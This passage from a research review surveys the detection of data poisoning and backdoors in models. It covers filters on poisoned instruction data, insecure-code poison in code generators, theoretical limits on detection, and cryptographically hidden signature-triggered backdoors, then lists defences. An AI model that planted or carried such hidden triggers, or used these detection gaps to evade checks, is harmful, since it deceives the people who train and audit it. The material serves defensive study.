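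They tried four ways to filter this data, using mathematics questions. Three were anomaly detectors, each applied separately to the instructions, the responses and the two together. The fourth was a language model that judged the quality of each example. Five of the ten resulting tests found none of the poisoned examples. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to the responses, caught 39% of them, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

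Such a flag is strong evidence by the standards of this section, about 5 bits, because CVDD flagged only about 1.3% of the clean examples. But removing the flagged examples would still leave 61% of the poison, and 50 poisoned examples were enough to triple the recovery rate in some tests. A defender also wouldn't know in advance to choose CVDD and apply it to the responses, since the same detector found nothing in the instructions.

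The tests on instructions have another weakness. All the poisoned instructions follow one template, "Please provide a question about" followed by a topic, but Furukawa and Oprea discarded this repetition by removing duplicates before running the detectors. Judging by the reported scores, only about five distinct poisoned instructions remained. Counting how often each template occurs in the full dataset would probably have revealed more than giving each instruction an anomaly score.

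### Code that works but isn't secure

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested detectors on poison with no trigger. Each training example paired a task description with Python code that did the task. The poisoned examples had the same descriptions, and their code still worked but contained a security flaw. Improta trained three code models on about 1,200 examples, of which up to 20% were poisoned.

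The table gives F1 scores. The spectral-signature scores are for the model on which that method worked best. The static analysis was done with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without running the code or training a model.

| Share poisoned | Flagging everything | Spectral signatures | Static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
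| 15% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

When 20% of the examples were poisoned, spectral signatures did better than chance, since half the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it missed three quarters of the poison. Activation clustering reached 0.40 at best and often flagged much of a clean dataset. Both methods depend on the poisoned examples having something in common in the model's internal representations. A shared trigger provides that, but insecure database queries and badly stored passwords may have little in common beyond being insecure.

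Static analysis did better because it checks the code for flaws directly. It found 58% of the poisoned examples at the lowest poisoning rate and 62% at the highest, so its F1 score rose mainly because poison made up more of the data. It also flagged between 4% and 8% of the clean examples. Deleting flawed code is useful whether an attacker or a careless programmer wrote it, so the defender doesn't have to prove that anyone poisoned the data. The method only works for flaws that someone has already described in a rule. The study also used small models and a small dataset.

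### When poison and natural data are the same

Better detectors might catch many of these poisons, but some theoretical limits apply to every detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a detector with no information about the structure of the clean data cannot distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features.

Suppose a collection of street photographs contains 500 vehicles with a small yellow square on the side, all labelled "bus". An attacker may have added the square as a trigger, or it may be a bus company's logo. If both explanations would produce exactly the same files, no test of the files can tell them apart, however much computing power it uses.

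This limit applies to training data when the defender doesn't know what clean data should look like. The theorem by Pichler and colleagues covers the opposite case, in which the defender knows the clean distribution but not the poison. In the example, a defender who knew that no bus company used a yellow square could tell immediately that the data was poisoned.

Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under that assumption, they can detect it with an algorithm that has theoretical guarantees and works in practice. The assumption suits an attack with a conspicuous trigger that reliably overrides everything else in a picture, but not a general preference like those in Phantom Transfer. An attacker who accepts a weaker backdoor may also be able to evade the algorithm.

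### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a limit on testing models. The attacker is a dishonest company or contractor that trains a model for someone else. It doesn't need to poison the data, so even a perfect data filter would find nothing.

One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a hidden check to an ordinary model. If small changes to an input encode a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Someone who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test can forge one, meaning no test whose running time grows only moderately with the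 size of the problem. Exhaustive search is far too slow, since trying every possible 128-bit code would take more than 10³⁸ attempts.

Someone who can read the model's internals may be able to see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simpler family of models, which calculate many random features from each input and learn only how to weigh them. The attacker draws the features from a secretly altered distribution. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell this distribution from the correct one, so the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Checking that the company followed the training procedure doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker changed only the random numbers.

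The stronger proof doesn't cover modern language models, whose features come from training. Neither result shows that someone who can only add data could create such a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The proofs rule out only efficient tests, while the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues applies to a test with unlimited time.

Both limits are consistent with the proof by Esfandiari and colleagues that effective poison cannot be exchangeable with clean data. Their test starts with known clean data, which supplies the information missing in the bus example. The test also needs an input that activates the backdoor, and if the backdoor is signature-based, only someone with the secret key can produce that input.

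### What defenders can still do

A buyer who distrusts the company that trained a model can train a new one from scratch, using trusted code and their own random numbers. This removes any backdoor that the company added during training, although it may cost far more than the buyer can afford. Retraining doesn't help if the poison is in the data, because the new model will learn it too.

Training the existing model further takes less compute but is less reliable. Chaudhari and colleagues trained their poisoned 14-billion-parameter model for three more passes on clean reasoning data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model to prefer correct mathematical reasoning lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but reduced the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 64% to 51%. Goldwasser and others have since worked on removing backdoors without detecting them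 first, which would avoid the limits on detection.

Records of where data came from can provide evidence of poisoning that the examples themselves don't contain. If all 500 photographs with the yellow square came from one new account, poisoning becomes a much more likely explanation. The records also let a developer remove everything from a suspicious contributor without judging each example.

With instruction data like that in Phantom Transfer, a developer could also keep the questions and have a trusted model write new answers. Paraphrasing the poisoned answers preserves their content and, evidently, part of the hidden preference. New answers would be free of the biased teacher's influence unless the attacker had also altered the questions, as Draganov and colleagues did for their conditional attack.
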